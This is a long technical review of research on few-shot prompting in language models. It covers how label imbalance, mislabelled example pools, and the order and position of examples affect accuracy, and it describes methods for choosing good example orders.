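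Accuracy can hide the same bias when the queries are as unbalanced as the examples. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), models had to spot mistakes in chains of reasoning, and between 66% and 95% of the examples were correct steps, so a model that called every step correct would have scored well. In one comparison, few-shot prompting caught 42 of 104 wrong steps, while the paper's proposed separate predictor caught 93 and accepted 96% of the correct steps. The paper therefore reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

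### When every example has the same label

In the extreme case, all the examples in a prompt share one label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested this with short descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks", to be labelled "dog" or "cat". All eight examples were labelled "cat", and Liu scored the models only on descriptions of dogs. The control prompts had a balanced mix of labels. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

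| Model | All eight "cat" | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 86 |

Several of the smaller models did poorly even with balanced examples, where random guessing would score 50%. Some of the same models got 90% to 100% right with no examples. Qwen3-8B's accuracy still clearly collapsed, but only when the examples were heavily skewed toward "cat". It got 42% right with seven "cat" examples and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" examples. Adding more examples did not help Pythia-1B, which still scored 0% with sixteen "cat" examples.

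Answering "cat" every time may be rational, because eight "cat" labels out of eight fit the rule "always answer cat" perfectly. Liu offers two pieces of evidence that something else is happening. In the first, the examples had nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), which suggest no sensible rule. Four models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers. A Bayesian learner could arguably do the same, though, since eight nonsense labels are good evidence that the next label will be nonsense too.

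The second piece of evidence comes from inside the models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the right answer about equally with "cat" examples and with balanced ones, but the later layers overrode it. In Pythia-1B, Liu inserted the outputs of three attention layers from a run with balanced examples into the run with "cat" examples. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 of the balanced prompt. So the models had the information they needed but did not use it.

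A set of examples can include several labels and still leave one out. In Liu's test with four animals, when none of the examples had the label "dog", Pythia-1B's accuracy on dogs fell from 78% to 1%, and Llama-3.2-1B's fell from 78% to 44%. The shop's examples also leave out OTHER, although the instruction may limit the drop in accuracy.

In Liu's experiments, calibration worked on an arithmetic task but left a 40-point gap on the animal task. A single correct "dog" example placed just before the query did better, raising accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example placed first had no effect.

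These were base models, without instruction tuning, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. Tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them plain text. With its own conversation format, the tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B had a gap of only 18 points, and another tuned model did better with the one-label examples than with the balanced ones. In the earlier paper *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022), four positive examples gave an average accuracy of 87.8% on Amazon reviews, and two positive and two negative gave 83.3%. A model that called every review positive could not have scored 87.8%, so one-label sets do not always cause a collapse. The smaller number of examples may be one reason it did not happen here.

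### Correct examples that do harm

Balanced labels are not enough if the inputs are unrepresentative. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* distinguishes whether an example is correct from whether it is useful. An example is correct if its answer is right for the task, and useful if the model does better on the intended queries with it than without it.

To test whether correct examples can be harmful, the researchers gave models 32 examples from SST-2 and altered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Each alteration reversed a sentence's sentiment with a small edit and updated its label to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, and replacing "can" with "can't" makes it negative. Every example included an instruction to output only "positive" or "negative", so the task was always clear. The researchers randomly chose which examples to alter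 and ran each condition 100 times. The results below are for unaltered test sentences.

The control prompts had neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east," in place of examples. The table shows average accuracy for some of the 15 models.

| Model | No examples | 32 original | All 32 altered | All 32 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
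| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |

With all 32 examples altered, 12 of the 15 models did worse than with no examples. Five of them lost less than one point, but seven lost more than five points. Larger models generally held up better, though Llama-2-70B, for example, lost more than the 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that so many reversals teach a model to expect one even in plain sentences. The control supports this explanation, because examples with no sentiment at all did much less damage than correct examples containing a reversal.

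Most of the accuracy loss came when hardly any ordinary examples remained. Llama-2-7B scored 98.5% with a quarter of the examples altered, 95.0% with half and 80.3% with three quarters. A few odd examples in a large set are therefore a small risk, at least for a task this easy.

On hard logic puzzles with eight examples in the prompt, adding distracting facts to the examples and shuffling their premises lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its 53.0% without examples. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its 56.5% without examples. Gemma-4-31B scored slightly higher without examples (87.3%) than with the original ones (85.9%), so examples, good or bad, may make little difference to a strong model.

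### Wrong labels in the pool

The pool is the collection of solved cases from which a prompt draws its examples, and in practice some of its labels are wrong. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) measured how much wrong labels hurt decision models, which take a text and a fixed set of possible answers and output a probability for each answer. Companies use these models for tasks such as routing support tickets or choosing a tool. Most of the tests used Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, and Bodner repeated the main ones on six other models. For each query, the program found the 20 most similar texts in the pool and put at most three for each answer into the request.

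With correct labels, these examples made Jev more accurate. It gained between 5.9 and 11.2 points on each of three datasets, and 7.7 on items new to the study. Four of the six other models also clearly improved on the new items, but the average gain was only 1.1 points because Perplexity's Decider Flash lost 14.5. On legal clauses, Decider Flash scored 93% without examples, 39% to 45% with correctly labeled ones, and at least 86% when the same examples had wrong labels. Bodner could not explain this. Jev's gain fell to between 0 and 3 points when the pool of examples had the natural, uneven mix of categories or came from an earlier year than the queries.

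Bodner then gave 30% of the pool wrong labels. When the wrong labels were random, Jev lost 3.9 points compared with a clean pool. When they came from the categories most similar to the right one, the kind of mistake a tired person makes, Jev lost 7.0 points and was no longer clearly more accurate than without examples. The six other models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them fell well below their accuracy without examples. With 10% of the pool mislabelled in this way, Jev lost only 1.8 points and the examples still helped considerably.

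Min and colleagues found that random answers did little harm, but their examples had no particular connection to the query. Bodner's were the query's nearest neighbours, which may explain these losses. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that models readily follow the labels of cases that resemble the query.

A wrong label removes correct evidence and adds false evidence. To separate these effects, Bodner took 1,057 items whose prompts contained three correct examples and changed one, two or all three of them. Relabelling the examples with different wrong options lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deleting them, so most of the harm came from the false evidence. Giving them all the same wrong option lowered it by another 13.2 points. With all three examples changed, the two gaps grew to 27.6 and 20.2 points. All six other models also lost more accuracy when the wrong labels agreed,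 by 6.3 points on average.

The last result is a form of majority-label bias. Bodner tried to predict it with a simple model that starts with each option's probability without examples and adds weight for every similar example with that label. The model predicted a penalty of 6.7 points when the wrong labels agree, about half the measured penalty, so each additional example with the same wrong label seems to have more effect than the one before. Scattered mistakes in a pool therefore do less harm than a systematic one, such as a colleague filing every damaged delivery under BILLING.

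Checking labels by hand helped only slightly. Correcting a random 10% of a pool with 30% wrong labels recovered 0.7 points, and correcting the 10% that the program retrieved most often recovered 1.0. Bodner advises dropping an example whose label is in doubt, since a missing example hurts accuracy less than a wrong one.

The same study also tested adding one-line descriptions of the options. For a catalogue of invented tools with names like "Mossgate Queue", descriptions raised Jev's accuracy by 25.0 points and the other models' by between 16.8 and 39.8. For customer requests and legal clauses, where the option names were already clear, the descriptions changed Jev's accuracy by a point or less. As with the label explanations that Yin and colleagues deleted, a description matters when the model can't get the meaning from elsewhere.

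Bodner planned and ran the study alone and chose which techniques to repeat based on their results on Jev, so the listed effects may apply best to that model. All the tasks were in English and had a single right answer.

### When balance and resemblance conflict

When every query gets the same examples, they can be chosen at random or balanced so that each label appears equally often. *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. Random examples may miss a rare label altogether. In one dataset of tweets sorted by emotion, only 9% show optimism. Balancing the examples raised the F1 score for optimism from 0.568 to 0.618 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.497 for Mixtral-8x7B, but only from 0.619 to 0.628 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Overall scores changed by about two points at most.

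Equal numbers of examples per label can also mislead a model by making rare labels seem common. On four lopsided datasets of offensive text, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that balanced examples did worse than examples in the data's own proportions. The choice depends partly on whether missing a rare case is worse than raising a false alarm. The prompt can also state the proportions, but they have to be current. In Bodner's tests on consumer complaints, Jev was 11.5 points less accurate with last year's proportions than with the true ones. With proportions estimated from 100 recent complaints, its accuracy was within about a point of what it achieved with the true ones.

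When a program picks the examples most similar to each query, a complaint about a double charge will get mostly examples labelled BILLING, because it resembles other billing complaints. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) found that such examples tend to share the query's correct label and that models often give the label they see. The tendency to give the majority label therefore helps in this case.

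In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing that pull. The task was to predict a category for a new row in each of 19 tables, such as customer or patient records. One prompt had the eight most similar rows, and the other had eight rows chosen from the 32 most similar to make the labels as even as possible. Balancing lowered both models' accuracy on every dataset, with the average falling from 84.2% to 76.7% for Gemma3-12B and from 82.6% to 72.0% for Qwen3-8B. The balanced rows were also less similar to the new row, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the lower similarity.

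Another of their results suggests that the labels matter a great deal. A simple vote among the eight nearest rows, with closer rows counting for more, got 85.5% right without a language model, while the best of four models reading the same rows got 85.3%. So the mix of labels near the query carries most of the available information about these tables, and forcing an even split discards much of it. When the neighbours were already split four to four, three of the four models beat the vote by up to 3.6 points, so looking at more than the labels can help in those cases.

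*In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) reports a similar negative result on text with many categories. Showing a fixed number of examples from each of the nearest categories did not beat showing the nearest examples regardless of category.

Choosing examples only by similarity is also risky, because the nearest ones may all share a label that is wrong for the input. Swapping one of them for the closest example with a different label would be less drastic than an even split. In Liu's test, Qwen3-8B scored 0% with no "dog" among its eight examples and 42% with one.

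## How much does the order of examples matter, and why?

Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's answer, even when the examples and their labels stay the same. Researchers found very large effects in the models of 2021. In a more systematic 2025 study, reordering usually changed accuracy by about two points, nearly as much as changing the examples themselves.

### The early findings

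Zhao and colleagues, who described majority-label bias, also tested order, using the same 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and the same film reviews. They drew ten sets of four reviews and tried all 24 possible orders of each set. Reordering alone could raise accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. Even with only two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

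Much of this came from recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When two positive reviews came before two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "negative". When three positive reviews came before a single negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, so the last example had more influence than the majority. A model that answers "negative" that often can score at most about 60% on a balanced test set.

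The bias also affected factual questions. With four examples in the prompt, the model repeated the first example's answer 8.5 points more often than that answer was correct, the second's 8.3 points, the third's 14.3 points and the fourth's 16.1 points. Liu's single "dog" example, which helped just before the query but not at the start, also fits this pattern.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran the other well-known early study, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They too found that order could make the difference between random guessing and nearly the best results of the time. The effect appeared at every model size they tried and did not depend on a particular set of examples. An order that worked well for one model did not work well for another. The study covered eleven text-classification tasks, though later papers sometimes cite it for reasoning tasks.

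Scores did not reliably vary less with larger models. Zhao and colleagues gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 five random sets of examples, each in an arbitrary order, so the spread in its scores reflects both selection and order. For sorting news by topic, the standard deviation was 10.9 points with four examples and 2.6 with eight. On DBPedia, it rose from 5.8 points with four examples to 7.8 with eight.

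### Measuring order against selection

The early studies showed how far an unlucky order could lower accuracy, but not how much a typical reordering matters compared with a change of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in one experiment, using 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

For each task, one study drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders, making 100 prompts. It scored every prompt on the same 500 test questions. Order sensitivity is how much accuracy varies when the same examples appear in different orders. Selection sensitivity is how much it varies when the examples change but the ordering rule stays the same.

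Sets of different examples can be in "the same order" only under some convention. Li and colleagues sorted each set alphabetically by label and then by text, or only by text if the task had no labels. They defined an order as a fixed rearrangement of the sorted list, such as moving the fifth example to the front, and applied each order to every set.

An invented grid with three sets and three orders shows the calculation. The entries are accuracies in percent, and the spreads are standard deviations.

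| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Spread along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 78 | 80 | 82 | 2.0 |
| Set B | 77 | 73 | 75 | 2.0 |
| Set C | 81 | 83 | 79 | 2.0 |
| Spread down the column | 2.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | |

Order sensitivity is the average of the row spreads, which is 2.0 points. Selection sensitivity is the average of the column spreads, (2.1 + 5.1 + 3.5) / 3, or about 3.6 points. The ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity is 1.8, so accuracy varied more with the choice of examples than with their order.

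In the real experiment, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 accuracy points and selection sensitivity averaged 2.25, which is 14% higher. The next table shows both for each dataset, averaged over all models. Prompts contained twice as many examples as there were categories in the classification tasks, and eight examples in the two mathematics tasks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

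| Dataset | Examples | Order | Selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 8 | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 28 | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| New York Times, by location | 20 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| New York Times, by topic | 18 | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| MATH | 8 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

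The ratio of selection's effect to order's effect averages 1.09 for the five classification tasks and 1.46 for the two math tasks, in which the model writes out a solution. Selection matters about equally in both groups, but order matters less for math. One likely reason is that recency bias has little effect there, because the answer to one word problem is rarely a plausible answer to the next.

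### What two points of spread means

If the accuracies of different orders follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.97 points, two orders picked at random differ by about 2.2 points on average, and the best and worst of ten differ by about 6. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger range of 39 points, but their most extreme results came from a small model with four examples. On AG News with eight examples, the spread was 2.6 points for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, close to the 2025 figures, and 7.8 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

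Some combinations of model and dataset were still very unstable. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model had an order sensitivity of 8.8 points on DBPedia and a selection sensitivity of 13.2. In a larger run with 128 orders, its average accuracy on that dataset was only 32.6%, compared with 77.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Something else about the prompt evidently did not suit the larger model, and its scores then varied a lot.

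Within some model families, larger models varied less, as the Qwen2.5 figures show, but there was no consistent trend in the ratio.

| Model | Order | Selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
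| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

GPT-5-nano has the lowest ratio, and Li and colleagues describe it as the model most sensitive to ordering. This is true only relative to its sensitivity to selection, since three other models in the table had a larger order sensitivity. Its ratio is low because order mattered more than selection on AG News, DBPedia and MATH, while the two mattered almost equally on the other four datasets. If the model's reasoning varies between runs, its score would also change a little on identical prompts, which would add to both measured sensitivities.

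The accuracy in each cell of the grid depends partly on how well the order suits the example set. That match varies along both rows and columns, so it raises both measures and pulls their ratio towards 1. A ratio near 1 therefore does not necessarily mean that some sets are better than others and that some orders are better by a similar amount. In the invented grid, each of the three orders averages 78.7%, so no order is better in general, but order still affects accuracy within every set.

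Chance has the same effect on the ratio. Suppose rearranging the examples changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of the 500 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. Two orders would then typically differ by about 1.4 points even if neither was really better, which corresponds to an order sensitivity of 1 point. But chance doesn't explain all of the measured variation, because orders that did well on separate development questions also did better than average on the test.

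Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, and a brief search found no 2026 measurement of example order on the strongest models. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of order in somewhat older closed models. They rearranged the material inside the query, for instance by swapping two answers that the model had to compare. When GPT-4o mini had to say which answer people preferred, swapping the answers lowered its F1 score from 0.56 to 0.51. Adding examples to the prompt did not prevent the drop, as the score then fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

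### When the answers change but the score does not

Reordering examples can change many individual answers while accuracy changes little, because newly correct answers may offset newly wrong ones. *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an indication of how often answers can change when the task is to reverse a three-letter string. For each query, the researchers considered all 360 prompts that can be made by choosing four of six examples and putting them in order.

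Llama-2-7B answered 98.5% of the queries correctly with at least one of the 360 prompts, but only 4.5% correctly with all 360. For MPT-7B, another open model, the figures were 98.7% and 11.9%. These gaps exaggerate the usual difference between two prompts, since a model that is wrong even 1% of the time will probably fail at least once in 360 attempts. The gaps also reflect the choice of examples, not only their order. But they show that the outcome depended on the prompt for more than 85% of the queries, which matters to someone who needs consistent answers.

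### Moving the whole block of examples

The whole block of examples can also move within the prompt while their order stays the same. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested this on eight tasks with ten open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Chat models usually receive a system prompt with general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou put the same five examples at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message. Only the last position puts the examples after the query. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU in percent.

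| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6 |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9 |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5 |
| Start of the user's message | 68.7 |
| End of the user's message, after the query | 45.2 |

The three positions before the query gave nearly the same accuracy, with no statistically significant differences. Putting the examples after the query lowered accuracy by about 24 points by these averages, and by 18 to 21 points in the paper's separate pairwise comparison. The introduction mentions swings of up to 20 points in one place and up to 50 in another, so the averages are a safer guide. The score without examples is suspiciously low for four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. Some of the models could probably answer many more of the questions but did not give their answers in the expected form. If so, the table overstates what the examples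 taught them.

Smaller models changed their answers more often when the block of examples moved. On a textual entailment task, moving the examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers, but fewer than 10% of the 70-billion-parameter version's. In summarisation, nearly all outputs changed when the examples followed the query, even for the largest models. However, a summary counted as changed if its overlap with the reference summary moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even small differences counted.

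No position for the examples was best for every model and task. On GSM8K, putting them after the query instead of at the start of the system prompt lowered the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The large model also did best on several tasks with the examples at the start of the user's message, close to the query. For most prompts, it is enough to put the examples before the query and test the exact position only if small differences matter.

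### Why an ideal learner would ignore order

The order of examples drawn at random from a pool carries no information about the task, so a Bayesian learner ignores it. The researchers in these experiments shuffled the examples at random, so by that standard all of the order sensitivity is error.

Order can be informative in other prompts. If the examples are in date order and the shop changed its filing rules in March, the later examples are a better guide to the next message. Order also matters in ordinary writing, where the sentence just before a gap is usually a better clue to the missing words than one from several pages earlier. It therefore makes some sense for a model trained on such text to give recent material extra weight, especially since nothing in a typical few-shot prompt shows that the examples are in random order. This would explain recency bias, but the experiments described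 here do not test it directly.

### How the model's design makes order matter

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They use a causal attention mask, which lets each position in the text draw only on itself and earlier positions. The mask is needed because the model learns by predicting the next word, and could otherwise copy that word from the text.

With the shop's two examples, about a double charge and a cracked kettle, the mask works as follows:

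1. If the double charge comes first, the model processes that message without any information from the kettle example.
2. It then processes the kettle message with the double charge available for comparison. What it stores about the kettle can therefore reflect the contrast between the two.
3. The query comes last and can draw on both examples, but only in the form in which the model has stored them.
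4. If the kettle comes first, the roles are reversed. The model stores both examples differently, so the query has different material to work with.

Position encodings, the numbers that mark each word's place in the text, are a second source of order effects. A model needs them to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", but they also mark which example came first and which is closest to the query. Changing the prompt alone may not counteract this. In *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Youn and colleagues could not reliably make a model ignore order through wording and formatting, and succeeded only after modifying its positional mechanism.

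The mask may also explain why examples after the query work badly. The model processes the query before it reaches the examples, and it cannot revise what it stored. Only the few positions after the examples can combine the two. Cobbina and Zhou suggest two broader causes, the strong influence of early text in masked models and the tendency of training data to put examples in fixed places, but they did not test either.

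### The first and last examples

Pham and colleagues studied how the order of examples affects a model's internal state. They looked at the final layer's state at the last position of the prompt, because the model predicts the next word from it. They put five examples in all 120 possible orders, with the same query, and compared the resulting states. The models included GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and the tasks ranged from sentiment to arithmetic.

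Orders with the same first example tended to produce states that clustered together, and so did orders with the same last example, though less strongly. Pham and colleagues also calculated how much a small change in each part of the prompt would alter the final state. The beginning and end had the most influence, and the middle had the least.

The first example had more influence on the state than the last, but this may still be compatible with recency bias, because similar states do not show which label a model prefers. Two orders that open with the same review could produce similar states, and the model could still lean towards the label of whichever review comes last. The two studies also measured different things on mostly different models. *Order Matters* wrongly describes Zhao and colleagues as finding an over-reliance on early examples, when they found an over-reliance on late ones.

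To explain the influence of the first example, Pham and colleagues analysed an idealised transformer with a causal mask. The first position can draw only on itself, so later text doesn't affect it. They proved that, under their assumptions, all the other positions move towards the first position's state as the number of layers grows. Two prompts that start with the same word therefore converge to the same state.

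Taken literally, this argument implies that any two prompts with the same first word get the same answer, even if their examples and queries differ, which is clearly not true of real models. It also cannot explain why the first example matters in a prompt that always opens with the same instruction. At most, it describes a tendency that real models, with a limited number of layers, partly overcome.

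Measurements in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fit that reading. In the first 40 of its 80 layers, the last position gave 80–90% of its attention to the first token. This share fell to 20–40% between layers 40 and 60, and varied between 40% and 70% in the final layers. Heavy attention to the first token is a known feature of transformers, called an attention sink, and does not by itself mean that the content of the first example shapes the answer.

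Pham and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch, with and without the mask and with and without position encodings. The beginning of the prompt had extra influence in networks with a mask but not in those without one. Without a mask, the influence of the end remained strong under one of three common position encodings but not under the other two. So the mask accounts for part of the first example's effect. The last example's effect depends on how the mask and the position encoding work together, which the researchers could not fully explain.

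### A shuffle that a masked model cannot undo

A model could ignore the order of its examples by sorting them into a standard order before using them. Any shuffle would then give the same sorted list and the same answer. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified masked transformer cannot do this sorting, however many layers it has.

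Suppose the input is the list C, A, B, and the network has to put A, B, C in the same three positions. Position 1 must hold A, but A is at position 2, and the mask stops position 1 from using anything later. Position 2 has the same problem with B, which is at position 3. Undoing any shuffle that changes the order means moving at least one item to an earlier position, so the network always fails for some inputs. This happens even though the task includes a description of how the list was shuffled, which an ordinary prompt would not.

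Alur and colleagues also found two ways around the result. The first is to remove the mask, after which two layers are enough. In their experiments, this raised a small network's accuracy from random guessing to nearly perfect. The second is to keep the mask and add blank tokens after the list. Blank positions 4, 5 and 6 come after all three items, so the network can copy A, B and C into them in the right order. The content of the blank tokens doesn't matter because the network uses them only as space. Alur and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason why writing out reasoning helps language models.

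If so, models that reason before answering should be less sensitive to order, but the data from Li and colleagues do not show this. The two distilled DeepSeek models, which were trained to write out their reasoning, were the most sensitive of all. However, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged only 12.4% on MATH in the larger run, which is very low for a model of this kind, so the test probably did not let it reason in full. A fair test would compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

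The theorem rules out sorting in place, but a model can ignore the order of examples without sorting them. In the number-prediction task from the Bayesian experiments, for instance, the only facts about the examples that affect the best estimate are their number and average. The query comes after all the examples, so the mask doesn't prevent a model from averaging them there, and the average is the same in any order. The theorem also covers only networks made up entirely of attention layers. For both reasons, it doesn't show that masked models must be sensitive to order.

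### Small networks trained on the task

If the mask and position encodings were enough to cause order sensitivity, every network that has them should show it. Researchers can test this on small transformers trained from scratch. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a network trains on long sequences of input-output pairs from many different functions to predict the next output.

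Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained an eight-layer network of this kind, with a causal mask and position encodings. Each prompt had 20 related datasets of 50 points each, followed by points from the task itself. The related datasets showed what the hidden numbers behind such tasks usually look like, much as a description does. The network then predicted the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

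The researchers shuffled either the order of the datasets or the points within them, ten times for each of 60 test cases. They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Predictions from different orders diverged by an average of 0.0002 when they shuffled the datasets and 0.0001 when they shuffled the points. The average divergence from the ideal Bayesian prediction was 0.005. For a probability near 50%, a divergence of 0.0002 is a change of about one percentage point, and 0.005 is a change of about five. Order therefore affected the predictions much less than the network's other errors did, and those were already small.

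This shows that a masked network with position encodings can learn to be nearly insensitive to order. However, the test was fairly easy, because the prompt also had 20 points from the task itself. Zhu and colleagues found that with this many points, even a network without the related datasets could come close to the ideal prediction, so shuffling those datasets could not change the answer much. Shuffling the 20 points themselves, or using fewer of them, would have been a harder test.

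In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 networks with only 4,051 parameters each on groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. The networks treated the two effects as interchangeable, to within their ordinary prediction error. This result is only loosely related to few-shot prompts because the researchers exchanged single symbols, not solved examples.

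In both studies, order carried no useful information during training, and the networks learned to treat it that way. Language models, however, learn from text in which order nearly always matters. The most likely explanation is that the mask and position encodings make order sensitivity possible, and training determines how much of it remains. If so, further training on shuffled examples should reduce the problem in language models too, as Cobbina and Zhou propose for the position of the example block.

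Ignoring order can make predictions worse when the data have a structure. Zhu and colleagues also predicted air temperatures from climate records, with two related datasets from the same region in each prompt. They compared their ordinary network with a version that ignored order when combining the related datasets. When the training data covered the whole year, the ordinary network did better, with a test loss of −2.33 against −2.18 (lower is better). When they trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second, the ordinary network's loss rose to 7.13 and the order-blind version's to −0.20. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network relied on patterns across the datasets that held in one season but not the next.

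## How can a good order be found, or the effect of order removed?

Eight examples have 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible orders, and sixteen have about 21 trillion. Testing them all is impractical, but a program can test a sample, or use a score that is quick to compute to guess which orders will work. Another approach is to change how the model processes the examples so that their order matters less or not at all. This usually requires further training or access to the model's internals, whereas most ways of searching for a good order need only the model's answers.

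### Scoring orders without labelled data

Lu and colleagues noticed that most bad orders fail in the same way, by making the model give nearly every input the same label. This means that an order can look suspicious even when nobody knows the right answers. Their method needs no data beyond the examples themselves:

1. Put the four examples in all 24 orders, which gives 24 prompts.
2. Let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes a new input of the same kind, such as another film review. The model also writes a label for it, which the method discards because it may be wrong.
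3. Pool the new inputs, and have the model label all of them with each of the 24 prompts.
4. Score each order by how varied the labels are, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

The score is the entropy of the labels, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of inputs that received each label. If an order leads the model to label 12 of 24 reviews positive and 12 negative, the entropy is 1, the maximum for two labels. If the model labels 22 of them negative, the entropy is 0.41. Lu and colleagues call this global entropy. They also tried local entropy, which averages the entropy of the model's label probabilities for each input, and so penalises orders that lead the model to give one label a probability near 1 on every input.

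The table shows accuracy on film reviews (SST-2). The last column gives the accuracy of the four orders that did best on the labelled validation data, which is the highest that any choice of four orders could reach.

| Model | Average order | Chosen by global entropy | Best four in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 58.9 | 63.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
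| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 | 80.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.7 |

Across eleven classification tasks, global entropy improved accuracy by 13% on average, and local entropy by 9.6%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 56.5% counts as 13%. The largest GPT-3 had little room to improve on film reviews, but it rose from 71.2% to 76.3% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Lu and colleagues also tried choosing orders by holding back two of the four examples as a test set. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the orders chosen that way reached only 71.4% on film reviews.

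Entropy measures quality only indirectly. A model that labelled inputs at random would get the highest possible score, so the method works only when one-sided answers are the main problem. Like calibration, it also suits only tasks whose labels are roughly balanced.

### Testing random orders on a development set

With labelled data, a program can measure each order's accuracy directly. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders of each example set, scored them on a development set of up to 1,000 labelled questions, and tested the highest-scoring order on 500 other questions. They compared it with the order that did best on those 500 questions.

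In classification, trying 16 to 32 random orders was enough to find one that reached over 98% of the best sampled order's accuracy. When the model writes out an answer, it took 64 to 100 orders to pass 95%. In both cases, gains levelled off at about 250 development questions.

Trying so few orders is enough because the best of 32 random orders beats about 97% of all orders on average. But if accuracy across orders follows a bell curve with the study's typical spread of 2 points, the best of 32 orders is about 4 points above the average, the best of 128 about 5, and the best of all 40,320 about 8. Some of that spread comes from chance in which test questions were used, so the real differences are smaller.

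The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds, because an average order already reaches most of that figure. The table shows averages of the detailed results for small open models. The classification row covers three datasets (New York Times topics, New York Times locations and DBPedia) and 12 models, and the GSM8K row covers 11 models.

| | Average order | Chosen on the development set | Best of 128 on the test |
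|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 54.2 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
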